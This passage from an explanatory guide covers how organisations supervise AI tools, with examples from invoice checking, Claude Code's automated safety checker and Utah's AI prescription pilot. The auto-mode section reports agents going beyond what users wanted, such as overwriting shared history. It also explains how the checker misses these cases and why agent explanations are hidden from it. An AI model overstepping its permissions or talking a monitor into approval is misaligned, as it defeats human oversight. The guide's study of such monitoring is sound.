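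The mix of seeds matters too. Suppose 30 of the 40 seeds are wrong amounts, of which the clerks find 24 (80%), and 10 are duplicate invoices, of which they find two (20%). The overall catch rate is still 65%. But if the 13 real errors they found were nine wrong amounts and four duplicates, the estimate becomes 9 ÷ 0.8 + 4 ÷ 0.2, or about 31 errors, which is an error rate of nearly 8%. The team should estimate each kind of error separately, which takes more seeds. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends pooling results and using a large library of items that represent the threats officers have to find.

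Every seeded error also has to be removed before anyone acts on it, because a clerk who misses one approves a payment for the wrong amount. The software should give each seed a marker the clerk can't see and block the payment whatever the clerk decides. It should then restore the original note and return it for a real check. At the end of each batch, someone should confirm that all 40 seeds are accounted for. If the payment system can't guarantee the block, the team should run the test on copies of old invoices instead.

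Reading 40 seeds would take about $200 of the clerks' time, and someone has to prepare the seeds. Planting them all in one week would make errors unusually common, which by itself tends to make people more willing to report one. Planting ten a week for four weeks would give a more realistic figure. Ten a week is 2.5% of notes, which is within the range airports use.

Managers may be tempted to rank clerks by their scores, but 40 seeds each are too few. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. It reached 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, after about 100 projected threats per officer. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test k times as long as one with reliability r:

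k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If clerks differ as much as airport officers do, k is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.48 for 40 seeds, so more than half of the variation in the clerks' scores would be luck. Buser and colleagues say that scores with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching that level took an average of 214 projected threats per officer.

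Seeds also become less effective over time. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because officers got better at finding threats or because they had seen the same images before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%. They also warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no projected threat. Similarly, a clerk who has just found a seed might check the original note less carefully when it comes back.

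### Practice with the tool's failures

If the clerks miss too many seeded errors, the next step is training. Telling them that the tool makes mistakes probably won't be enough, since the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. A different kind of training has people work with the tool while it fails, so they catch some errors, miss others and then see which ones they missed.

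The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that seeing an AI's errors can change behaviour. Students who saw the correct answers were much less likely to accept an AI's wrong answer if it had already been wrong four times than if it had been right. Students who didn't see the correct answers did not adjust significantly. A training session therefore has to reveal the errors, because a clerk who practises on 40 notes without finding out which were wrong may learn very little.

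But those students had seen an AI that was wrong every time, and no firm would use such a tool. Practice with too many failures could teach clerks to reject sound notes. In the betting game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues, five confident errors in a row made people bet less on later answers, and they won less money. A trainer can reduce this risk by telling clerks that the exercise contains far more errors than normal work, and by scoring the sound notes they reject as well as the errors they miss.

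Neither experiment tested a training course, and both ended within a single session, so neither could measure how long any benefit would last. The 2010 review's conclusion is a reason to expect modest results. But the training costs only $200 per clerk, for the four hours it takes to read 40 old notes at six minutes each. The team can compare catch rates on new seeds before the training, a week after and three months after. If the improvement has gone by the third test, the team will have to repeat the training or change how people do the checks.

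### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

One way to keep human checks effective is to make a clerk read the invoice and record the amount before the AI tool's note appears. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Other versions make people wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it.

Early studies of people deciding before they saw the AI's advice were encouraging. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) review a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which deciding first reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation did. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often. Green and Chen reported in 2019 that deciding first made the combined decisions more accurate.

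Spillner and colleagues then ran their own test and got the opposite result on over-reliance. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the wrong prediction for four of the 15. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other half had to make their own first.

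Spillner and colleagues' abstract reports no evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, but their detailed results are worse for the method. People who decided first had about 58% higher odds of agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people were more open to the AI's suggestion after working on a case themselves. They also suggest that the method may have succeeded in some earlier cases because the AI was more accurate than the people using it. Agreeing with a more accurate AI more often improves people's decisions, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

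The finding rests on only four wrong predictions, and the participants had nothing at stake. Predicting whether a student will drop out is also very different from reading an amount on an invoice. Participants who disagreed with the AI couldn't look up the answer, so accepting its prediction may have seemed reasonable, whereas a clerk who disagrees with the tool can look at the invoice again.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows both a benefit and a drawback of hiding an AI's answers from people. On 122 questions where a model had low confidence, some people saw its two most likely answers. They became much more accurate where the model was right, but not significantly more accurate where it was wrong. Others answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. They didn't show this pattern of over-reliance, but where the model was right, they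 were 25 points less accurate than the people who saw its answers.

In the safest version of this procedure for the accounts team, the clerk types the amount, the software compares it with the tool's answer, and any mismatch goes to a second person along with the invoice. The clerk's first answer stays on record, so the tool's note can't change it. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but it means the clerk no longer settles the disagreement alone, which is the step at which people in Spillner's study deferred to the tool.

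If this doubles the cost of a check to $10, using it on the 20 large invoices adds $100 a week. At an error rate of 1%, unchecked errors on those invoices would cost an average of $1,000 a week, so the procedure pays if it raises the catch rate by more than ten percentage points, which can be tested with seeds. The procedure fails if clerks can open the tool's note in another window, or if they get used to copying the amount from the order without looking at the invoice.

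### Interfaces that respond to trust

Extra steps waste time when people are already careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested systems that intervene only when a user's trust is very high or very low. Each participant worked through 30 problems with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were members of the public answering science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing from written symptoms.

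The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

The adaptive system added reasons to support its answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. These changes reduced misplaced reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Misplaced reliance here means the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of right advice they rejected, counting only cases where they had first disagreed with the AI. The 38% reduction came from moments of low trust. In the least successful setting, the supporting reasons reduced misplaced reliance by 9%.

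Always giving everyone supporting reasons worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. A plain ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. But telling distrustful users that the AI was "thinking" did not help, and it was misleading because the AI was doing no extra work.

This would be hard to build into an office tool. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people about their trust after every problem, and none of their methods for inferring trust from behaviour reliably identified when it was high or low. Their participants also learned the correct answer each time, which rarely happens at work. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and only one experiment used a real language model. In that experiment, over-reliance at moments of high trust fell from 56% to 42%.

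High trust is sometimes justified. If a tool is right 99.9% of the time on a task, slowing down everyone who trusts it wastes time. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes an alternative that compares how likely the person and the AI are each to be right on a given case. This method reduced over-trust without causing under-trust, but it requires estimating each person's accuracy as well as the tool's.

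An accounts team that buys its software probably can't add any of this itself, but it could ask the vendor for a pause that a manager can switch on for one kind of invoice when clerks catch fewer of the seeded errors. A ten-second pause on each of 400 notes a week takes 67 minutes, or about $56 of staff time. Clerks may spend the ten seconds looking at something else, so the team should measure the catch rate again after switching the pause on.

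### Fewer and larger decisions

A team can also ask people to check fewer items so that they have time to check each one properly. At six minutes each, 400 notes take 40 hours, a full working week. If the team's trial justifies checking only the 20 large invoices and a random 20 of the others, the work takes four hours.

Luciana Rousseau, head of client innovation at Morson Group, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* that people supervising fast systems should concentrate on "exceptions, consequences and behavioural signals." In ITPro's example, an agent that handles invoices could settle small differences within a tolerance the finance team has agreed, and send unusual cases, with the supporting records, to a person. Changes to a supplier's bank details would go through a separate check that the agent doesn't control. This advice comes from practitioners rather than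 an experiment, but it reserves people's time for cases where an error would do the most harm.

Decisions that cover many cases need more care. A manager who approves a rule to pay any invoice within 2% of its order makes one decision instead of hundreds, but if the rule is wrong, every payment under it may be wrong. The manager should test the rule on last month's invoices before approving it. Someone should also check a sample of the payments it lets through, since a sensible rule can still produce bad results.

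People supervising an AI agent can often choose between reviewing each step and reviewing a plan or the finished work. They seem to pay more attention to plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Reviewing steps can still be worthwhile. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that shows people the intermediate steps of a complex task, and concluded that precise decisions at those steps are critical to making it work. A reviewer who approves 50 steps out of habit gets little from seeing them. It would probably be better for the agent to show three steps with checkable results, then stop before doing anything irreversible.

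The length of each review session also matters. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of airport officers whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. The first drop was 2%, but the decline accelerated as the shift continued. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers usually changed position about every 20 minutes. At that length, the four hours of invoice checks would take 12 sessions. The right limit for clerks may be different, and the team can find it by comparing how many seeds people catch early and late in a session.

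Reviewing fewer notes makes the catch rate harder to measure. If one note in 20 contains a planted error, a team that reviews 40 notes a week plants only two a week and needs 20 weeks to reach 40. The team could plant more, but errors would then be more common in the test than in normal work, and the clerks would probably catch a larger share of them than they usually do.

### Giving routine checks to software

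Some checks need no judgement, such as comparing every bank account with the approved list. A program can do this as accurately on the 400th invoice as on the first, so the team should automate such comparisons before asking anyone to do them by eye. A second AI model can do checks that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a vague description on an invoice matches the goods ordered.

A well-documented example is the automated check in Claude Code, which blocked far more dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment than the 1,053 testers did. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits within the project. For most other actions, a fast first stage decides whether to block, with instructions to err on the side of caution. A slower second stage then reconsiders any action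 the first one flags. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person.

The second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic's staff, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both stages. The 17% comes from 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

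The checker sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision. It also found that the checker was less accurate when it saw both the explanations and the results of earlier commands. An accounts team could copy this by giving a second model the invoice and the order, but not the first tool's approval note.

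The second model can still miss errors that both models make. Suppose the tool gets eight notes a week wrong and the second model catches 80% of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, it misses 1.6 errors a week. But if it shares the faults that cause half of the tool's errors, and catches none of those and 80% of the rest, it misses 4.8 a week and its real catch rate is 40%. Seeded errors that a person invented could hide this weakness, because the second model might catch 80% of them and still miss the mistakes it shares with the tool. The team should therefore test it on errors the tool has made in real use.

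Claude Code's checker may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, since both are Claude models. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work has not agreed to let it overwrite the work's shared history. In such cases, the checker and the agent both seem to have read too much into the user's instruction. A model from another developer might do better, but it could also misread a vague instruction.

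The checker also has to be checked. A third model would need checking too, so at some point the team needs a measurement that doesn't depend on any model's output. A person can read a random sample of the notes the checker passed and of those it blocked. Outside testing also helps. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test its checker, made changes, and then had it tested again, partly on cases Anthropic had never seen. Across all the test cases, the share of dangerous actions the checker missed fell from 12% to 7%. The cases were artificial and designed to defeat the checker, so neither figure is its miss rate in ordinary use.

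### Comparing automated with manual approval

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

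These percentages don't show how often harm occurs in either mode, because they leave out every session that wasn't flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and ten in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged those ten and 149 others under manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions would contain serious harm. If they flagged the ten and 407 others under the automated check, 2.4% would. The results would match Anthropic's even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the safety systems also flag dangerous attempts that the automated check has already blocked. The bias could also make the automated check look worse than it is.

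Users weren't assigned to a mode at random either. Anthropic had not yet made the automated check the default, so people who turned it on may have been doing different work. The model that graded the sessions could have made mistakes. Anthropic had the same commercial interest in the outcome as in its experiment on testers. It also reported that business customers who used the automated check produced about 25% more code submissions. The result on harm agrees with the experiment on testers, which had a fairer comparison, so it is some evidence for the automated check, but not enough to show that the check halves serious harm.

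Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also says that someone who already approves every action carefully might be worse off with the automated check. A firm's choice therefore depends on how well its own people check, which it can measure. The accounts team could give its clerks and a second model the same set of notes, 40 containing real errors the tool has made and several hundred sound ones, and count the errors each misses and the sound notes each rejects.

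## Reducing review in steps, and restoring it when things change

Once the accounts team knows its tool's error rate and its clerks' catch rate, it can decide where to check less. There are useful levels of review between reading every note and reading none, and moving one level at a time limits the damage if the team has misjudged the tool.

### Four levels of supervision

| Level | What people do | Record needed to reach it | What the tool may do |
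|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | A clerk does the work, then compares it with the tool's draft | None | Read copies of invoices and orders |
| Approval of each output | A clerk checks every note before it takes effect | A short test in which the notes save time and clerks catch most seeded errors | Put notes in a queue for approval |
| Sampled review | A clerk checks a random share of the notes | A full trial with an error rate below the task's threshold | Schedule ordinary payments to approved suppliers |
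| Review of exceptions | A clerk checks the notes that the tool or a rule flags, plus a small random sample | A low error rate among the notes that nothing flagged | Also send routine requests, such as for a missing document |

The team should set a level for each task separately. It might check a sample of the amounts on ordinary invoices, approve every amount on large ones, and keep the search for duplicates at the draft level because the tool misses too many. At every level, a person releases the money, and the tool can't change a supplier's bank details.

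The trial takes place at the draft level, where the clerk has already written down an answer. A tool that passes could go straight to sampled review, but it is still worth having clerks approve every note for a few weeks. This shows whether the tool works as well in the live queue as it did in the trial, and lets the team measure how many errors clerks catch when they see the tool's answer first.

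Reviewing only exceptions needs a different kind of evidence, because the tool now helps decide which notes people see. Like confidence scores, its flags save work only if the unflagged notes contain few errors. The team can find that out only by continuing to check some of them.

Permissions and checking should change at different times. If the tool starts emailing suppliers in the same week that clerks stop reading every note, few people will be watching when it first uses the new permission.

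### How hospitals entrust tasks to trainees

Trainee doctors start under supervision but eventually have to treat patients without it. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed that supervisors should decide task by task when a trainee no longer needs supervision. He called the tasks entrustable professional activities, units of work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee has shown they can do them alone. The Association of American Medical Colleges later listed 13 that new graduates should be able to do without direct supervision when they begin their hospital training, including entering and discussing orders and prescriptions.

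Ten Cate's scale has five levels: the trainee observes, acts with a supervisor in the room, acts with a supervisor on call, acts unsupervised, and finally supervises others. A trainee can be at different levels for different tasks. For example, they may take a patient's history alone but still need a supervisor in the room to insert a line into a vein.

Having a supervisor on call is like reviewing exceptions, because the trainee decides when to ask for help. In a 2020 article, ten Cate and Chen list humility among the qualities supervisors should look for, along with capability, reliability, integrity and agency. Humility here includes recognising one's limits and asking for help. A supervisor who has seen a trainee do this on one ward can reasonably expect it on another. But a tool that flags blurred scans correctly may still fail to flag a possible duplicate, so the accounts team has to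 test its flags on each task.

Medical educators also distinguish one-time permission from standing permission. A supervisor may let a trainee do a procedure tonight because the case is straightforward, without certifying the trainee to do it alone from then on. Offices make similar exceptions when busy. If a manager lets a batch of notes through unchecked at month-end, that shouldn't become normal practice until the tool's record supports it.

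Hospitals rely heavily on supervisors' judgement for these decisions, so managers can't use the hospital system to work out how many cases are enough. A pilot in Utah has tried to put numbers on the steps.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic handle prescription renewals. The system asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

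Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before full automation. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires less. Doctors must review renewals before they reach the pharmacy only for the first 250 patients overall. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, a summary of an article by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, gives the same figures for the first two phases. Doctronic may have planned a stricter rule than the contract requires.

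The difference matters because the contract's list of about 190 drugs covers nine classes. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would show with 95% confidence that the overall error rate was below about 1.2%. Spread evenly, those 250 would provide about 28 in each class, enough to show only that the class's error rate was below about 10%. Blood thinners, with just five drugs on the list, could easily have fewer than 28. Reviewing 250 in every class would take 2,250 renewals but would support the 1.2% figure for each class.

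If a dangerous mistake occurs once in 1,000 renewals, checking 250 would still have a 78% chance of missing it. The second phase would help, since 1,250 clean renewals would put the error rate below about 0.24%. But in that phase, the patient may already have taken the medicine by the time a doctor finds a mistake.

Doctors disputed some of the renewals in the run, at least by the measure the state published. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information on the other 9%. If doctors disputed 22 renewals out of 250, for example, the true rate of disputes could plausibly be between 6% and 13%. A dispute isn't necessarily an error, because a patient whose doctor wants a new blood test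 may be safe on the drug.

A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of all the recommended renewals. The 97% figure is probably too favourable, because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, so the extra review could only raise the approval rate. A second doctor might have questioned some of the undisputed 91%. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a symptom it didn't ask about. Utah's AI office has begun an independent review.

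The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that such caution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That seems right, since an unnecessary referral leads to an extra consultation, while a wrong renewal can injure someone.

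About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's analyses rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

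The pilot has moved more slowly than its contract allows. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate refills soon. But in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve each recommendation. Either few patients have used the system or someone has chosen to prolong the first phase.

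That caution makes up for a gap in the contract. The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Under its terms, the first phase ends after a certain number of patients, however well the AI has done. The state can end the agreement at any time, but it would have to decide after seeing the results whether they were bad enough to do so.

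Utah's newer pilots also use the staged approach. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes eight acne creams and gels.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne treatments) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews every case before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
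| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Error rate excluded by a clean first stage | Above 1.2% | Above 3% |

A shorter first stage is reasonable for treatments whose most likely side effects are redness and dry skin. The licensing board also improved the process by choosing a physician to oversee Nolla's reviews. Two other companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight, so regulators can refuse if the first phase goes badly. One of these companies, August AI, will also handle refills. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says prescribers will review its refills before they reach the patient, and afterwards only in later phases.

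### A sampling rule that adjusts itself

Utah's stages only reduce review, unless someone intervenes. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for factory inspection that can both reduce checking and restore it. An inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are sound, then checks only a random fraction. As soon as the inspector finds a faulty item, full checking starts again.

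The accounts team could use i = 50 and f = 10% for ordinary invoices. The share of notes it ends up checking depends on the error rate p, and the formula comes from the average length of the two phases. The chance of 50 sound notes in a row is (1 − p)^50. On average, full checking lasts for

(1 − (1 − p)^i) ÷ (p × (1 − p)^i)

notes, and sampling lasts for 1 ÷ (f × p) notes before an error turns up. At an error rate of 1%, these come to about 65 notes and 1,000 notes. The clerks check all of the 65 and about 100 of the 1,000, which is 165 out of 1,065, or about 16%. In general, the long-run share checked is

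f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i).

| Error rate | Average length of full checking | Average length of sampling | Share checked | Share of all notes with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 notes | 1,000 notes | 16% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 120 notes | 333 notes | 34% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 240 notes | 200 notes | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1,930 notes | 100 notes | 96% | 0.4% |

The plan works even if nobody knows the tool's error rate. As the tool gets worse, the clerks find more errors and spend more time checking every note. With these settings, escaped errors peak at about 2.2% of notes, when the tool's error rate is about 4%. Dodge designed the plan to guarantee such a limit.

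The guarantee assumes that clerks find and correct every error in the notes they check. If they catch only 20%, a tool with a 5% error rate will produce as many findings as a tool with a 1% error rate and perfect checkers. The clerks will then check 16% of notes instead of 59%, and about 4.8% of all notes will still contain an error. Since people tend to catch fewer errors when errors are rare, the team should keep seeding the sample with errors. Finding a seeded error shouldn't restart full checking, because the tool didn't make it.

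Fifty sound notes are also much weaker evidence than a full trial. A tool with a 5% error rate has about an 8% chance of getting the next 50 right, and it gets repeated chances to do so. This risk is tolerable under the plan because the next error found in the sample ends the reduced checking. The plan should therefore follow the trial, not replace it, and it is unsuitable for large invoices, which still need full review.

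Sampling costs money even when the tool is good. At a 1% error rate, the team would check about 59 of its 380 ordinary invoices a week, which costs $295 and prevents about $118 in losses. The team spends the other $177 to find problems early. A 5% sample would halve the checking but take twice as long to reveal a problem.

The warning still comes late. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 10% while the team is sampling one note in ten, a clerk will find the first error after 100 notes on average. That takes little more than a day, but about nine other errors will have escaped by then, at a cost of $1,800. When the team knows something has changed, it should return to full checking without waiting for a clerk to find an error in the sample.

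### Changes that should restart full checking

A new version of the model is the clearest reason to restart the trial. The team should run the new version on a stored set of old invoices, then check all its live notes until it passes. The old version's record is still some evidence, like a record on a similar task, but it shouldn't be enough on its own for the new version to pass.

Vendors don't always announce updates, so the team can ask for notice in the contract and record the version number with every note. It could also run the same 30 invoices through the tool every Monday. If several answers differ from the previous week's, something has probably changed. Some tools' answers vary from run to run, so the team should first repeat the test a few times on one day to see how much variation is normal.

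Changes to the instructions need the same treatment, because a sentence added to fix one supplier's invoices can affect everyone else's. Changes to the data, such as a new order system, need it too. But if only one supplier redesigns its invoice, checking that supplier's notes in full for a while is enough.

A new kind of task starts at the draft level, no matter how well the tool does its existing work. Doctronic's founders hope to add injectable drugs, which they left out of the first list for safety. Records from pills wouldn't show whether the AI asks the right questions about an injection. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an AI system after adoption and doesn't face the same scrutiny again.

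Improvements can also make a record out of date. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found some referrals overly cautious. This might help patients, but the 91% agreement rate describes the system before tuning. The newly approved renewals would be ones the system used to refer to doctors as doubtful, so doctors should review those first.

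### Updates that are better on average

Suppose the tool makes 16 errors in a week's 400 notes, 12 of them on handwritten invoices. The clerks have learned this, so they check every handwritten invoice and catch all 12, and the firm acts on the other four. The vendor then releases a version that makes only eight errors in 400 notes, one on a handwritten invoice and seven on printed ones. The clerks still check only the handwritten invoices, so the firm acts on seven errors, nearly twice as many as before, even though the tool's error rate has halved.

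In experiments for *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had people learn through practice when to accept an AI's recommendations, then gave them an updated AI. Updates that made the AI more accurate could make the combined decisions worse if they introduced errors where people had learned to trust it. The researchers measured an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Ordinary retraining didn't preserve compatibility on three high-stakes prediction tasks. Penalising new errors during training improved it, though this sometimes reduced accuracy.

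Their systems were classifiers, but language models have the same problem. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. With extra training, they reduced negative flips by up to 40%. This shows that developers can make them less frequent, but not how common they are in current commercial tools.

An update can also disrupt work that depends on a tool without making the tool's answers worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of its programming answers that would run as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A person could easily delete the marks, but an automated system that ran the output directly would have failed.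 An invoice tool that starts writing dates in a different order could cause payment errors even if it reads every date correctly.

The team can look for negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, by running both versions on last month's 1,600 invoices. Someone should read all of these cases to see what they have in common, because a total score would not show the pattern. If most come from printed invoices with two dates, for example, the clerks need to know before they start using the new version.

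### How people adjust to changes and errors

Clerks may keep their old habits after an update even if someone tells them about it. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a dissertation completed at Eindhoven University of Technology in December 2025, studied how people use AI over repeated encounters. It used repeated legal decisions, a delivery-planning task with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a time after its performance changed.

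Participants also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with the AI. This could be good judgement, since one mistake is weaker evidence of unreliability after 500 sound outputs than after five. But according to the dissertation, the recovery of trust may not always be appropriate. A clerk who has forgiven the old version's occasional errors could be just as tolerant of a new version that makes many more.

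Other evidence suggests that people often don't revise their opinion of an AI after seeing a result. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed their experiment in which people had adjusted their estimates of an AI's accuracy about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. They found that 67% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. When people did report a change, it was close to what Bayes' rule implies. Larger surprises made a change more likely.

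Biswas and colleagues warn that people who give the same answer as before may still have changed their belief slightly. Someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, should raise that estimate only to 82% after one more correct answer, and might not bother to report the change. The result on people who did change their answers also partly reflects selection, since it leaves out everyone who didn't. Still, a manager shouldn't assume that clerks make small corrections with every note they read. A clear message such as "the new version misreads due dates on printed invoices" is more likely to surprise them enough to change how they check.

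People can also react too strongly to a tool's mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost money by avoiding the more accurate model.

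Later work has narrowed this finding. In a 2018 paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person, though these participants generally had not just seen the algorithm fail. The type of error may matter too, since confident errors made people more cautious for the rest of the betting game.

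*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies in risky settings, finds that when people report less trust in a system, their reliance on it doesn't consistently change to match. The evidence is thin, because few of the studies measured reliance after a system's performance got worse. After an error, some clerks might complain about the tool but keep approving its notes, while others stop using it. It is safer for a manager to set the new level of checking than to leave it to each clerk.

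### How much one error should change

The size of the response should depend on whether the error is surprising. If the tool's error rate is 1% and clerks check 38 ordinary notes a week and catch 80% of the errors, they will find about one every three weeks. A single error is therefore within what the team agreed to accept when it reduced its checks. Two in the same week would happen by chance only about twice a year, and three about once in five years.

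A month of full checking adds about $6,800 in staff time, while an error typically costs $200. If a manager ordered a month of full checking after every error, the team would rarely get out of it, because an error turns up about every three weeks. Dodge's original rule is milder, because full checking lasts only about 65 notes on average when the error rate is 1%.

Dodge and Torrey proposed a still milder version in 1951. After the first error, sampling continues, and full checking restarts only if another error turns up within a set number of sampled items. This avoids many unnecessary returns to full checking, but it reacts more slowly when a tool has got worse. It would suit ordinary invoices, especially between updates, when the team has no other reason to suspect a change.

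A single error can justify a much stronger response if the possible loss is large. If the tool puts the wrong bank account on a note, the team should stop it from handling account details that day, even if its average error rate is still 1%. The same applies if the tool does something it had no permission to do, because the trial's error rate for amounts doesn't show how likely that is.

The team should also look for the cause before deciding which work to check. A smudged invoice may affect one note, but confusing the delivery date with the due date could affect every note from a supplier, including notes that clerks approved weeks ago. In that case, the team should recheck that supplier's notes back to the last version or instruction known to have handled them correctly, and check all the supplier's new notes until the fault is fixed. If nobody can find the cause, the team can't tell which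 other notes are affected, so it makes sense to return the whole task to full checking.
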